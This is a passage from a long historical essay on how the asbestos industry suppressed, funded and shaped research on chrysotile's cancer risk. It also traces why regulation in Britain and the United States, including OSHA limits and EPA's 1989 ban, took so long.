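In 1949 the South African government was considering compensation for asbestos workers with cancer. It already accepted that amosite and crocidolite were dangerous and wanted to know about chrysotile, so it sent Schepers to ask the Americans and Canadians. Schepers says Vorwald told him that Saranac had done no cancer research on chrysotile and that none was needed.

Schepers then found slides of Gardner's mice, and a file labelled "Quebec Asbestos Workers" that contained nine human lung cancers and two mesotheliomas. He went on to Quebec, where the doctors at the two main asbestos clinics, Kenneth Smith and Paul Cartier, said they knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers. They were astonished to hear of eleven more. Schepers later learned that Ivan Sabourin, the chief lawyer of the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, had carried the cases to Gardner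 by hand between 1944 and 1946.

The doctors, Smith and Cartier, were responsible only for men still at work. Sabourin, the lawyer, was collecting cases from men who had left, because workers had begun to demand compensation for lung cancer. Since the cancer took a long time to develop, the doctors saw few of the cases and Sabourin saw most of them. Smith and Cartier could therefore sincerely believe that chrysotile was fairly safe without anyone lying to them.

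Schepers thought that 17 lung cancers and mesotheliomas in such a small workforce suggested a serious problem. They were a reason to investigate, but they don't give a rate, because six cases came from 6,000 current workers and the other 11 from an unknown number of former workers, over an unknown number of years. The two mesotheliomas are more striking because the disease is so rare. If the diagnoses were right, Saranac had evidence by 1946 of mesothelioma in chrysotile workers, about fourteen years before Wagner's paper on crocidolite. But these two cases could not have settled the argument about pure chrysotile, because Schepers found fibres of tremolite-actinolite, an amphibole, in a guinea pig that had breathed the laboratory's chrysotile.

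The account of what happened next comes almost entirely from Schepers's memory. He says that when he returned to Saranac about a month later, the mouse slides were gone from the files. Vorwald told him he had been in trouble for letting "a foreigner" see sensitive data. Lanza, by then a professor at New York University and Schepers's supervisor there, took him to see Brown, who asked Schepers to withdraw the report he had written for his government. Schepers replied that he had already mailed it. Brown flew to South Africa to get it back, which made officials there more curious about it.

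Smith, who had become medical director of Johns-Manville, soon wrote a report mentioning 11 cancers in Quebec asbestos workers, two of them mesotheliomas. Schepers believes these were the Saranac cases, and the numbers match. He guesses that Smith acknowledged them because the news might have reached the United States from South Africa anyway.

### A weak result and a strong one

Saranac eventually ran the experiment Gardner had wanted, this time for the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association. Starting in 1951, 179 mice of a strain that seldom developed cancer breathed chrysotile every day, at about the concentration American guidelines then allowed for workers. Another 181 mice were not exposed.

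After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice had lung tumours, compared with 5.5% of the controls. This is a risk ratio of 1.73, meaning that tumours were 73% more common in the exposed mice. But only about 17 exposed mice and 10 controls had tumours. If chrysotile had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear in about 15% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.8 to 3.7, so chrysotile might have nearly quadrupled the risk or had no effect. A scientist would have been right not to announce a cancer hazard based on those numbers.

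The experiment continued until all the mice had died. The laboratory's statistician, Stanley Kaszer, then gave the final calculation to Schepers, who had succeeded Vorwald as director. The ratio had risen to 5.7. Schepers doesn't give the number of tumours behind it, but the size of the groups makes chance a very unlikely explanation. If the controls had ended with only the 10 tumours they had at 14 months, a ratio of 5.7 would mean about 57 among the exposed mice, with an interval of roughly 3 to 11. More tumours among the controls would make the estimate more precise. As with asbestos cancers in people, most of the effect appeared late, after the 14-month count.

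This study had the control group and the resistant mice that Gardner's lacked, so the objections of 1943 no longer applied. But Schepers could not check what kinds of tumour the mice had, because Vorwald had taken the slides and records with him to Wayne State University. Schepers visited him, showed him the statistics and urged him to publish, since Vorwald's contract with the Quebec sponsors no longer bound him, but Vorwald never did. Schepers sent the figures to the sponsors but did not publish them at the time either, though he is more critical of Vorwald than of himself for staying silent.

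Some experiments went unpublished without a sponsor suppressing them. Schepers also ran a study, partly paid for by a cancer charity, to find out whether chrysotile made rats more likely to develop the lung cancers that beryllium causes. The two dusts interfered with each other and the result was unclear, so he published only a brief mention of it. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, but publication of the mouse work stopped even after the result had become clear.

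Lanza's role is hard to determine. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concluded that the asbestos industry, together with many of its insurers, systematically developed and then suppressed evidence that asbestos caused cancer. *Dust diseases* adds that Lanza was involved in Vorwald's dismissal from Saranac in 1953 and that in 1956 he dismissed W. E. Smith, a researcher at New York University, for his interest in industrial causes of cancer. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute complained in 1955 that Lanza's lobbying had ended his field studies. Yet Schepers says Lanza sent him to Saranac, made Vorwald run the second mouse experiment, asked for it to be finished, and recommended an extra year for Vorwald when Vorwald's contract ran out in 1952. Perhaps Lanza wanted the companies to know the truth but wanted it kept from the public, which would fit both accounts.

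### Were Gardner's tumours cancers?

In 1993 the epidemiologist Philip Enterline challenged the claim that Gardner had discovered a cancer hazard. According to Schepers, Enterline thought Gardner had found only adenomas, benign growths that mice often develop without any exposure. Enterline also took Gardner's application for more money as a sign that Gardner did not believe his own result. If Enterline was right, the finding that the sponsors cut was not evidence of a cancer hazard.

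Schepers replied two years later with Gardner's handwritten notes, which a court had placed in his care. He thought they showed that most of the tumours were malignant, but Gardner's descriptions of the 11 mice are more mixed.

| What Gardner recorded | Mice |
|---|---|
| Large adenocarcinoma (a malignant tumour), which had spread to the liver and spleen | 1 |
| Lung tumour with many other masses in the abdomen, type not given | 1 |
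| Possible fibrosarcoma, another malignant type, extending into the lungs | 1 |
| Mass that might be a tumour or the result of an abscess | 1 |
| Adenomas or adenoma-like nodules | 4 |
| Possible adenoleiomyoma, a benign type | 1 |
| No tumour | 2 |

Only one of the nine tumours is clearly a cancer, and at most four could be counted as cancers. Enterline was therefore wrong if he meant that Gardner saw only adenomas, and Schepers exaggerated when he said that most were malignant. The 81.8% figure is the rate of tumours of all kinds, so writers who call it a cancer rate are mistaken.

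Schepers's answer about the grant application is convincing, since scientists often repeat experiments they believe in. His argument that the companies would never have panicked over benign growths is less convincing, because executives facing compensation claims might well have panicked at the word "tumour". He also offered slides from Gardner's guinea pigs that seemed to show early cancers, but a review by the US National Academies found that guinea pigs that inhale asbestos develop only benign tumours. The same review makes his main claim about the mice more plausible, because rats and mice develop both benign and malignant tumours.

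The slides that could have settled whether the tumours were malignant disappeared. Schepers was also a participant, defending a man he revered and criticising Vorwald, who had died in 1976 and could not answer. His account of conversations deserves less weight than Gardner's notes or the 1948 letter, which show the same thing without it. The charge of suppression doesn't depend on the tumours being malignant. If the result was doubtful, publication would have let other pathologists examine it and other laboratories try to repeat it, as Gardner had wanted to do.

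### Pressure without a contract

Turner & Newall, the largest British asbestos company, tried and failed to stop Doll from publishing his 1955 study of lung cancer in its Rochdale factory. Tweedale (2007) describes the attempt using the company's archive in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, and credits Doll with courage for publishing anyway.

The archive also shows that Doll changed his drafts, and the revisions suggested that the dust regulations of 1931 had eliminated the cancer hazard at the factory. Some writers attribute this to company pressure, and Tweedale thinks the change may have helped Doll regain the company's favour, since it later invited him to continue his research. This is an inference, and Doll may simply have believed that the hazard was gone. He had little basis for that belief, because men who started work after 1931 had been exposed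 for barely two decades by the time of the study. He and a colleague, Julian Peto, later found excess lung cancers among workers first exposed after 1933.

The company had more power over its own staff. Its medical officer, Bill Kerns, resigned in 1965, appalled by the dust in the factories and by the company's refusal to let him publish cases of mesothelioma. In 1971 another company doctor, Hilton Lewinsohn, told Selikoff about several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that did not appear in the published studies.

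In the 1970s Turner & Newall got Doll and Peto to agree to publish nothing without its approval, an undertaking it had lacked in 1955. One manager worried that published figures had an "emotive impact" that newspapers made worse. In 1976 Peto presented early results at a conference in America, and the *Sunday Times* reported them the following year. The company complained to Doll, who apologised and promised that nobody would use the data in public again without permission.

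Peto then wanted to publish a fuller paper and sent the company a draft in September 1977. Its managers disliked it, but one of them advised that refusing permission would do more harm than good. They instead asked Peto to delete a passage on how chrysotile moves to the lining of the lung, where mesothelioma usually starts, or to call the idea speculation. They also disputed his estimates of past dust levels, called some of his wording on lung cancer emotive, and asked him to state that the views were his own. Peto kept the passage and the estimates, accepted some of the other suggestions, and published the paper in *The Lancet* in 1978.

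The main findings therefore reached print, but in a milder form than Peto might have chosen. His results discredited the British safety limit for asbestos dust, which industry doctors and scientists had largely devised. He called the limit "wildly wrong" only in a private letter, and later regretted criticising it "far too obliquely" in the paper. Tweedale attributes the indirect criticism to Peto being a fairly junior academic among powerful interests. Doll did not publicise the pressure either. In sworn statements for asbestos companies he never mentioned the attempt to stop his 1955 paper, and in one he said Turner & Newall had always cooperated with him.

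In South Africa, asbestos producers helped pay for work at the Pneumoconiosis Research Unit in Johannesburg, where Wagner was based, and could veto its publications. Wagner's 1960 paper on mesothelioma was still published. It is hard to measure how much else the veto kept out of print, because a researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper, leaving no rejected manuscript for historians to find.

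## How did paid research keep the question open?

By the mid-1960s, after Wagner's and Selikoff's studies, anyone with access to a medical library could read that asbestos caused cancer. A company could still withhold its own results, but the industry now had to answer findings that other people had published.

The industry relied on the differences between the asbestos minerals. Wagner's patients had breathed crocidolite, but more than 90% of the asbestos on the market was chrysotile. If crocidolite alone caused mesothelioma, the companies could give up a small part of their trade and keep the rest. In 1968 Turner & Newall wrote to a worried customer that its products contained white asbestos (chrysotile), which "has not been similarly implicated" in the disease. Tweedale and McCulloch quote the letter, from the company's archive, in *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes* (2004). British firms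 had stopped importing crocidolite by 1969, partly because stricter dust rules made it uneconomic.

### The argument for chrysotile

Over the next thirty years, chrysotile's defenders developed the argument that amphibole fibres cause mesothelioma because they are durable and stay in the lung for decades, while chrysotile fibres do not because they break up and disappear fairly quickly. When chrysotile miners got mesothelioma anyway, the defenders attributed it to tremolite, an amphibole that typically makes up about 1% of commercial chrysotile. They said chrysotile could cause asbestosis and lung cancer only in heavy dust, so a factory that controlled its dust could use the mineral safely. This last step became known as "controlled use".

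There is evidence for the claim about mesothelioma. Hodgson and Darnton (2000), in *The quantitative risks of mesothelioma and lung cancer*, compared death rates across groups of workers whose exposure could be estimated. For the same exposure, they put the mesothelioma risks of chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite in the ratio 1:100:500. The gap was much smaller for lung cancer, where they estimated that amosite and crocidolite were between 10 and 50 times as dangerous as chrysotile. They were less confident about lung cancer because data from two important groups conflicted. For a given exposure, chrysotile textile workers in Carolina had far more lung cancer than chrysotile miners in Quebec.

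Chrysotile can cause many deaths despite its low risk per fibre when it makes up nearly all the asbestos used. If a country used 95% chrysotile and 5% amosite, and people breathed them in those proportions, chrysotile would cause about 16% of the mesotheliomas and between 28% and 66% of the asbestos-related lung cancers, based on Hodgson and Darnton's ratios.

Baur and Frank (2021), in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, dispute these ratios. They argue that the ratios rest on poor exposure records, and cite research that attributes most of the apparent difference between fibre types to those records. They also object to studies that count the fibres left in patients' lungs. In one British study, only 2% of the fibres were chrysotile, although chrysotile made up as much as 90% of British asbestos use. If chrysotile can start a cancer before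 it disappears from the lungs, finding little of it decades later doesn't show that it was harmless.

According to Tweedale and McCulloch, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judged in 1976 that every type of asbestos causes both cancers, and could not identify a safe level of exposure. The types could still differ greatly in potency, because the agency was judging whether each mineral can cause cancer, not how many cancers a given dose will cause. In 1997 a panel of scientists in Helsinki agreed that chrysotile was less potent than the amphiboles but still caused mesothelioma.

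The scientific question is also separate from what to do about chrysotile. In 2008 a panel advising Canada's health ministry agreed that chrysotile caused lung cancer but was less likely than the amphiboles to cause mesothelioma. Fubini, a panel member, told the Canadian medical journal *CMAJ* (2008), "It has to be banned." The industry took the same difference in potency as a reason to keep selling chrysotile.

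### The trade associations

Quebec's mining companies had the most to lose. The province produced 80% of Canada's asbestos, and Canada supplied 40% of the world's chrysotile, with yearly shipments worth more than $160 million. In November 1966, executives of the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association met to discuss research on their workers' health. The minutes appear in RightOnCanada's *McGill's dismissal of complaints alleging improprieties in its asbestos industry funded research* (2013), an open letter on a campaign website. They record a consensus that the association should take charge of the research rather than leave it to universities or let it "fall in the hands of the Government". They give the example of the tobacco industry, which had launched its own programme and "now knows where it stands".

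The association privately accepted that the "three types of asbestos are in the same boat", and that chrysotile and amosite could also cause scarring and cancer in the right circumstances. But according to Tweedale and McCulloch, it publicly contrasted Quebec's supposedly healthy miners, who breathed "pure chrysotile", with American insulators, who breathed a mixture.

American companies also organised, forming the Asbestos Information Association/North America at Johns-Manville's headquarters in New York in December 1970. By the next year it had a budget of almost $300,000 to monitor medical conferences and papers and then start "lines of action". According to Tweedale and McCulloch, one of these was to smear Selikoff and then "start to tell the chrysotile story and discredit other fibers". This plan is hard to reconcile with an open inquiry into which fibres were dangerous, because the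 association had already decided on the answer.

Other groups later took over promoting chrysotile. The Asbestos Institute in Montreal, later renamed the Chrysotile Institute, was a registered lobby group for Quebec's mines and argued that people could handle chrysotile safely. The International Chrysotile Association, which producers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe help fund, still promotes that view in developing countries.

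### The McGill study

In 1966 the Quebec association set up an Institute of Occupational and Environmental Health, with mining executives on its board, to award research grants. By 1972 the association had spent more than $2 million on research. The main recipient was a team at McGill University in Montreal under the epidemiologist J. Corbett McDonald.

The team registered about 11,000 men, born between 1891 and 1920, who had worked for at least a month in Quebec's chrysotile mines and mills or in a small asbestos products factory. It followed them for decades. The design was strong, similar to those of Doll and Selikoff but with many more men. By the end of 1992, 8,009 had died, 38 of them probably from mesothelioma. *Mesothelioma in Quebec Chrysotile Miners and Millers* (McDonald, Case and colleagues, 1997) gives the figures by period.

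| Period | Deaths from all causes | Mesothelioma | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 857 | 0 | 0% |
| 1950–1974 | 3,405 | 6 | 0.18% |
| 1975–1984 | 2,208 | 15 | 0.68% |
| 1985–1992 | 1,539 | 17 | 1.10% |

Deaths from mesothelioma came an average of 47 years after the men started work, so the team's early reports were bound to look reassuring, whoever had paid for them. Up to November 1966, the team had found three cases among 2,413 deaths. An industry spokesman could have misled people by quoting that figure accurately.

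The 1997 paper attributed most of the cases to tremolite. In the Thetford Mines district, risk rose with years worked in one group of five mines but not with years worked in ten others. The lungs of 14 Thetford men who had died of mesothelioma held, on average, about eight times as many tremolite fibres as chrysotile fibres, although the men had overwhelmingly breathed chrysotile. This fits both the tremolite theory and Baur and Frank's objection, since tremolite stays in the lung and chrysotile does not. A comparison within the town of Asbestos avoids that problem. Workers at the factory, which used crocidolite and amosite, died of mesothelioma at 3.5 times the rate of local miners and millers, though this result rests on only 13 deaths.

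David Egilman, a doctor at Brown University, became the study's most persistent critic. Egilman, Fehnel and Bohme (2003), in *Exposing the "myth" of ABC, 'anything But Chrysotile'*, accused researchers funded by the Quebec association of blaming one contaminant after another. A 2002 draft, Egilman, Connolly and Fehnel's *Exposing the "Mystery" of ABC*, sets out the sequence. McGill researchers began by investigating oils in the ore and its packaging. In 1969 Wagner and a colleague removed the oils, and the fibre still caused mesothelioma in rats. In the late 1970s McDonald's team blamed crocidolite that the factory had used for wartime gas masks, and later it blamed tremolite. Egilman objected that each new explanation blamed something other than chrysotile, though scientists are supposed to drop explanations that fail.

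He also complained that the team never named the mines with high and low tremolite. The team cited a 1989 paper by Sébastien and others for the difference between them, but that paper does not contain the data, and Sébastien told Egilman's group that he had not studied the matter. Sébastien also co-authored the 1997 paper, which makes the same claim, and this weakens the suggestion that he disowned it, but the data are still missing.

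Another complaint concerns a 1998 paper on lung cancer. Some of its calculations implied that men in dustier jobs got less lung cancer. McDonald and his co-authors merged neighbouring dust categories until these results disappeared, and admitted in an appendix to "a degree of arbitrariness". RightOnCanada published Egilman's charge that they did this to make chrysotile look harmless. The charge is only partly convincing, because they described the method openly and the results they removed would have made asbestos look protective. But merging a category that shows apparent benefit with one that shows harm dilutes the harm. A finding that asbestos protects people from lung cancer should also have made them doubt their dust measurements.

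McDonald was not always open about his sponsors. At an American regulatory hearing in 1973, he said he was not associated with any asbestos producer. He listed the Institute of Occupational and Environmental Health among the bodies that gave McGill grants, but did not explain that mining companies ran it. When the journalist Paul Brodeur pressed him, he called the connection "very indirect". Of 36 papers from the project that Egilman's group checked, 14 acknowledged the association's money and 14 named no funder. By 1986, McDonald had also testified for asbestos companies at least seven times.

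McGill investigated after further complaints in 2012. According to The McGill Daily's *No evidence of research misconduct so far*, the dean of medicine said in April that a preliminary review had found no misconduct, but that the faculty lacked the records to judge definitively. In October a fuller review by Abraham Fuks, the university's research integrity officer, cleared McDonald. According to McGill University's *Report finds no evidence of research misconduct* (2012), Fuks concluded that McDonald had properly acknowledged industry money and that nothing suggested sponsors had influenced his analyses. Schachtman Law's *Egilman's Allegations Against McDonald and His Epidemiologic Research Are Baseless* reproduces more of the report. Fuks pointed out that McDonald had reported excess lung cancers from the start, which the companies cannot have welcomed, and that other groups had replicated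 his findings. He noted that the industry had supported Selikoff's group too, and accepted that it had tried to misuse the McGill data in policy debates.

Egilman and his co-signers replied that Fuks had not obtained the original data and had ignored the complaint about the merged categories. Both criticisms seem fair and leave the accuracy of some results in doubt, but they do not show that the sponsors dictated those results. The Quebec association could have benefited from an honest study by quoting its early figures and its comparisons between fibres while saying little about the lung cancers.

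### Wagner's retainer

In 1986 the American company Owens-Illinois, which had once made Kaylo insulation, began paying Wagner through its lawyers. The payments often exceeded $6,000 a month and probably totaled more than $300,000, a large sum for a British research scientist. Neither he nor the company disclosed them, and they came to light in legal discovery shortly before he died in 2000.

Baur and Frank note that in Wagner's own animal experiments chrysotile had caused about as many cancers as crocidolite, or more. But in a 1990 deposition he stated that "chrysotile does not cause mesothelioma", and said that amosite could, though probably only at very heavy doses. Tweedale and McCulloch report that Wagner had given the animal evidence much less weight than the international cancer agency did in 1976, a decade before the payments began. Owens-Illinois may therefore have chosen him because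 he already held a useful opinion, rather than paid him to change his mind. Nobody has established what he did for the money. One suggestion is that he was to help shift the blame in the medical literature towards crocidolite, which would have helped Owens-Illinois in court.

Whatever the motive, the secrecy itself did harm. Wagner's doubts about chrysotile carried unusual weight because of his 1960 study, and readers could not take into account a payment they did not know about. In a 1998 interview, he complained that lawyers and the press had hijacked the science and said he regretted ever having worked on asbestos disease.

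### Research for the courtroom

By the 2000s, the question of chrysotile mattered to many American companies that no longer sold it. Until 1977, Georgia-Pacific's joint compound, a putty for sealing the gaps between sheets of wallboard, contained 2% to 7% chrysotile. In 2005 the company faced more than 60,000 legal claims and a potential liability of nearly $1 billion. The Center for Public Integrity (2013), a non-profit newsroom, found from court records that the company then paid 18 scientists a total of $6 million for research that produced 13 journal articles. Its head of toxicology, Stewart Holm, directed the work under the company's lawyers, who told him to mark his notes as privileged, meaning protected from disclosure in court.

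Some of the research addressed reasonable questions. Consultants at the firm Exponent recreated the old compound and reported that 1970s laboratory methods had overstated the number of fibres in its dust. Fred Boelter of Environ, another firm on the project, denied that anyone had hired Environ to produce predetermined results and said its exposure models filled a gap in the literature.

The animal tests are harder to defend. David Bernstein, a toxicologist based in Switzerland, had rats breathe chrysotile, with or without joint compound dust, for six hours a day over five days. He reported that lungs exposed to chrysotile alone looked the same as those of rats breathing clean air, and took this to mean little or no risk of cancer. In the 1990s an expert panel that included Bernstein had endorsed two-year inhalation studies for testing whether fibres cause cancer. Holm acknowledged under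 oath that this was the preferred method but, on his lawyer's advice, would not say why the company had not used it. Bernstein had also worked on earlier experiments that used chrysotile as the positive control, a substance researchers include because they expect it to cause harm. According to a 1993 paper, the chrysotile caused lung scarring, lung tumours and mesothelioma in the rats.

Lawyers for people with asbestos diseases demanded Georgia-Pacific's files. In *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (2013), five judges of the New York Appellate Division, First Department, listed what the published papers had left out or misstated. None of the papers disclosed that company lawyers had reviewed the manuscripts. Two falsely stated that Georgia-Pacific had taken no part in the design, analysis or writing. Several described Bernstein's work as supported by a grant, although the company was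 paying him by the hour.

The judges held that the internal communications "could have been in furtherance of a fraud" and ordered a private judicial review of them. Such a review requires only a reasonable belief that the documents may contain evidence of fraud, so the order was not a finding of fraud. The judges also ordered Georgia-Pacific to hand over the studies' underlying data, because it planned to use the conclusions in court and could not fairly withhold the data behind them. The company denied fraud and said it had properly commissioned the research, disclosed its role and submitted the papers to independent peer review. Schachtman Law's *A Cautionary Tale on How Not to Sponsor a Scientific Study* (2013) objects that weak disclosures are common in journals and that plaintiffs' lawyers invest in research too. Both points are reasonable, but neither excuses a false statement about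 who took part.

Georgia-Pacific spent relatively little. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* (LaDou, Castleman and colleagues, 2010) reports that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler paid consultants almost $37 million between 2001 and 2008. Mechanics were suing the three carmakers over asbestos brakes. The paper also explains how such money can distort a field without anyone faking a result. Once scientists regard a question as settled, governments stop paying for more studies of it, and the companies that still want a different answer fund most of the new ones. A reviewer who later counts papers may find a majority on the companies' side and mistake it for a consensus.

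### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dispute

Tweedale and McCulloch concluded that scientific difficulties only partly explain why consensus on chrysotile took so long, and that political and economic interests explain the rest. There is still a good case that much of the dispute was slow, honest disagreement, and most of the evidence for it comes from their own work. Mesothelioma was rare and took decades to appear. Few employers had useful records of old dust levels, and most workers had breathed several kinds of fibre. Even the minerals were hard to separate, since the world's only amosite mine also produced crocidolite. Competent scientists could disagree for years under those conditions without anyone paying them to.

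Some of the industry's critics also had interests. McCulloch consulted for the plaintiffs' lawyers in a case against the asbestos company Cape. Egilman has worked for asbestos plaintiffs, though he says he has also testified for manufacturers. These ties are a reason to check their interpretations, but they do not change what the associations' minutes contain.

Company funding is therefore a poor test of manufactured doubt, because nearly everyone in the dispute was paid by someone. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications on eight industries and identified more specific practices, such as having lawyers manage research, controlling a study's design to ensure a favourable result, and concealing the sponsor's role. The McGill and Georgia-Pacific studies look quite different when judged by practices like these.

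| Test | McGill study | Georgia-Pacific studies |
|---|---|---|
| Could the research have produced an unwelcome answer? | Yes, and it found excess lung cancer | Hardly, because rats do not develop cancer in five days |
| Did the sponsor control the design or the text? | McGill's review found no evidence of it | Yes. Holm co-wrote most of the papers and company lawyers commented on drafts |
| Could readers see the sponsor's role? | In some papers | Only in part, and two papers falsely denied it |
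| Could outsiders check the data? | No, the original data are missing | Only after a court order |

A study can do well on these tests and still serve a campaign of manufactured doubt, so the sponsor's conduct outside the laboratory also matters. The most telling sign is a gap between what a company accepts in private and what it argues in public, as when the Quebec association said confidentially that all the fibres were in the same boat. Another sign is whether a company acts on its own theory when doing so would cost money. Peter Elmes, a consultant to the industry who thought the risk from chrysotile negligible, favoured using fibre free of tremolite. Turner & Newall's managers rejected the idea in 1983, replying that the mines gave no guarantees and that their own main consideration was cost. If they had believed that tremolite was causing the mesotheliomas, they would have had a strong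 reason to pay for chrysotile without it.

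## Why did regulation take so long, and how much of the delay was the industry's doing?

Britain regulated asbestos less than two years after the first adequate survey of asbestosis. Merewether and Price reported their survey in March 1930, and the Asbestos Industry Regulations, the first binding rules on the disease, followed in 1931.

But the regulations were narrow. They required employers to extract dust in factories that crushed, mixed or wove asbestos, but set no numerical limit on dust. They did not protect most people who used the finished products, such as the men who insulated ships' boilers or cut asbestos board on building sites. This was defensible in 1931, because almost all the known cases came from factories. It became harder to defend as the trade grew, and the gap was obvious after Selikoff's 1964 study of insulators. Britain did not close it until it made new regulations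 in 1969, which took effect in 1970.

Enforcement was also light. Inspectors preferred persuasion and brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 regulations in nearly forty years. A regulated factory could stay dangerous even if the lack of prosecutions meant that owners obeyed. Doll and Peto later found excess lung cancers among Rochdale workers first exposed after 1933. Anyone could see the dust in a shipyard, so secrecy explains little of the gap in the regulations' coverage.

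### Five million particles

The United States had no binding limit on asbestos dust for workplaces in general until 1971. The US Public Health Service had recommended one in 1938, after examining asbestos workers and measuring the dust they breathed. The recommended limit was 5 million particles per cubic foot of air, averaged over the working day.

According to Lemen and Landrigan, most of the workers in the study had less than five years' exposure, and only 66 (12%) had worked for more than ten years. Merewether's survey had already shown that asbestosis rarely appears so soon, so the study provided very little evidence about the limit's effect over a working life. Three people had asbestosis despite working in air below the limit. The investigators admitted these weaknesses and called the figure tentative "until better data are available".

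The figure stayed in use after better data arrived. Several states had adopted it by 1942. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body whose limits many regulators copied, adopted it in 1946 and kept it until 1968. Herbert Stokinger, a member of the committee responsible, told its 1956 meeting that such limits were "nothing but educated guesses", and suggested making the limits for cancer-causing substances 100 to 500 times stricter. He chaired the committee from 1962 to 1977 but did not apply his suggestion to asbestos. Lemen and Landrigan blame his change of position for much of the delay before 1970, but they give no evidence that a company caused the change.

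The limit was also hard to enforce by eye, because workers could not see dust in the air until it reached 20 to 40 million particles per cubic foot, four to eight times the recommended maximum.

### National limits at last

In 1970, Congress passed the act that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the first federal agency with power over workplaces in general. The act took effect in April 1971, and OSHA issued an asbestos limit the next month. Asbestos was also the first substance for which it wrote a complete standard. This speed suggests that part of the earlier delay occurred because no agency had the authority to act.

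By then, regulators were counting fibres rather than particles. They treated 2 million particles per cubic foot as roughly equal to 12 fibres per cubic centimetre, which would make the 1938 limit about 30 fibres. The conversion is crude, but it lets us compare the limits.

| Date | Limit (fibres per cubic centimetre) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | About 30 | Recommended |
| 1968 | 12 | Recommended |
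| May 1971 | 12 | Binding |
| December 1971 | 5 | Binding, as an emergency measure |
| July 1976 | 2 | Binding, under the standard of June 1972 |
| 1986 | 0.2 | Binding |
| 1994 | 0.1 | Binding |

In February 1972 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's workplace hazard research body, recommended a limit of 2 fibres. OSHA's standard that June kept the emergency limit of 5 and gave employers four years to reach 2. In 1976 NIOSH recommended 0.1, the lowest level that the usual microscope method could measure, and said that only a ban could fully protect workers from cancer. OSHA adopted the 0.1 limit eighteen years later.

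The industry caused part of that eighteen-year delay. In 1975 OSHA declared asbestos a human carcinogen and proposed a limit of 0.5. After industry lobbying, four senators and two congressmen objected that the proposal was economically infeasible, and OSHA dropped it without holding a hearing. The argument about cost was enough to stop the proposal, so the companies did not need to dispute that asbestos caused cancer.

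OSHA did not issue a new limit until 1986, eleven years after its 1975 proposal. It estimated that the 1986 standards would prevent 7,815 cancer deaths over 45 years, or about 174 a year. At that rate, an eleven-year delay would mean about 1,900 more deaths. This is only a rough guide to the effect of lobbying in 1975, because the earlier proposal was less strict and did not cover construction.

The courts also slowed OSHA down. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had to show a significant risk before setting any permanent standard, so each new limit needed a numerical estimate of the harm it would prevent. In 1983 OSHA issued another emergency limit for asbestos, but the industry sued and a court threw it out.

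### Ten years to write a ban

A workplace limit makes a product less dangerous to handle but leaves it on sale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began banning some uses of asbestos in 1973, starting with most sprayed asbestos. In 1979 it announced that it was considering much broader restrictions under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law that let it restrict chemicals posing an "unreasonable risk". It issued the broader ban in July 1989.

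In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) used EPA's archives to show that scientific analysis took up much less of the decade than members of Congress and others later said. From 1981 to 1983 the agency, under a Reagan appointee hostile to regulation, sought a voluntary agreement with the industry. By the spring of 1984 new leaders had two draft rules ready that together would have banned nearly all uses of asbestos.

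The drafts then went to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviewed major regulations. The review was supposed to take 60 days. The Asbestos Information Association, the manufacturers' trade group, privately lobbied the office to stop the rules, and the Canadian embassy soon did the same. The association argued that workplace limits were sufficient and that OSHA should handle asbestos, and the budget office adopted that argument. In September it told EPA staff that it did not intend to release the drafts, and it blocked work on them for nearly two years. It gave way only after a congressional investigation.

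EPA published a new proposal in January 1986 and needed almost three more years for hearings, comments and revisions. Twenty-five groups testified, and EPA officials sat through nine days of cross-examination. The 1976 law required some of this, but EPA did more than its lawyers thought necessary because it feared losing in court.

By Rothschild's count, these causes took up nearly seven of the ten years. The industry's role is clearest in the two years at the budget office, where the letters and meetings are on record. The administration's own politics contributed more than the industry did to the failed voluntary agreement. The hearings resulted more from the law and EPA's caution, although the trade association asked for much of the cross-examination.

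### Why the court overturned it

Asbestos manufacturers and their trade groups challenged the ban, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of it. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, accepted that asbestos is toxic and that EPA could use the 1976 law against it, but objected to how the agency had justified the ban.

The law required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, from a list that ran from warning labels to a total ban. Smith held that EPA had to consider these options in order, starting with the mildest, and estimate the costs and benefits of each. EPA had only compared no further regulation with no asbestos at all. It did not calculate how many lives stricter workplace controls would save because it believed that no exposure was safe, but Smith replied that Congress had not required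 zero risk.

He also thought some of the costs absurd. EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over thirteen years and cost $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Banning asbestos shingles would save a third of a life for at least $23 million. These were the worst cases. EPA expected the whole rule to save 148 to 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. A narrower ban would have looked much more reasonable.

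Most of the expected benefit came from brakes and similar products. Smith praised EPA's work on these and said he had been tempted to uphold that part of the ban. The obstacle was a study EPA had commissioned from mechanical engineers, who were unsure whether non-asbestos replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. EPA had not estimated how many people might die in the resulting crashes. It had also declined to assess whether the substitutes caused cancer, although some of them were known carcinogens. Smith wrote that "a death is a death", whether from asbestos or its replacement.

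Latency also weakened the ban. EPA had counted benefits only up to 2000 and treated later ones as an unquantified extra. Smith pointed out that because the disease takes decades to appear, this left out many of the people the rule was meant to save. But he also told EPA to discount future lives, giving them less weight the further off they were, and to base the discount on when people would fall ill rather than when they were exposed. Discounting this way reduces how much a regulator can justify spending to prevent a slow disease. At a rate of 3% a year, preventing a death 40 years away would count for only 31% as much as preventing one today.

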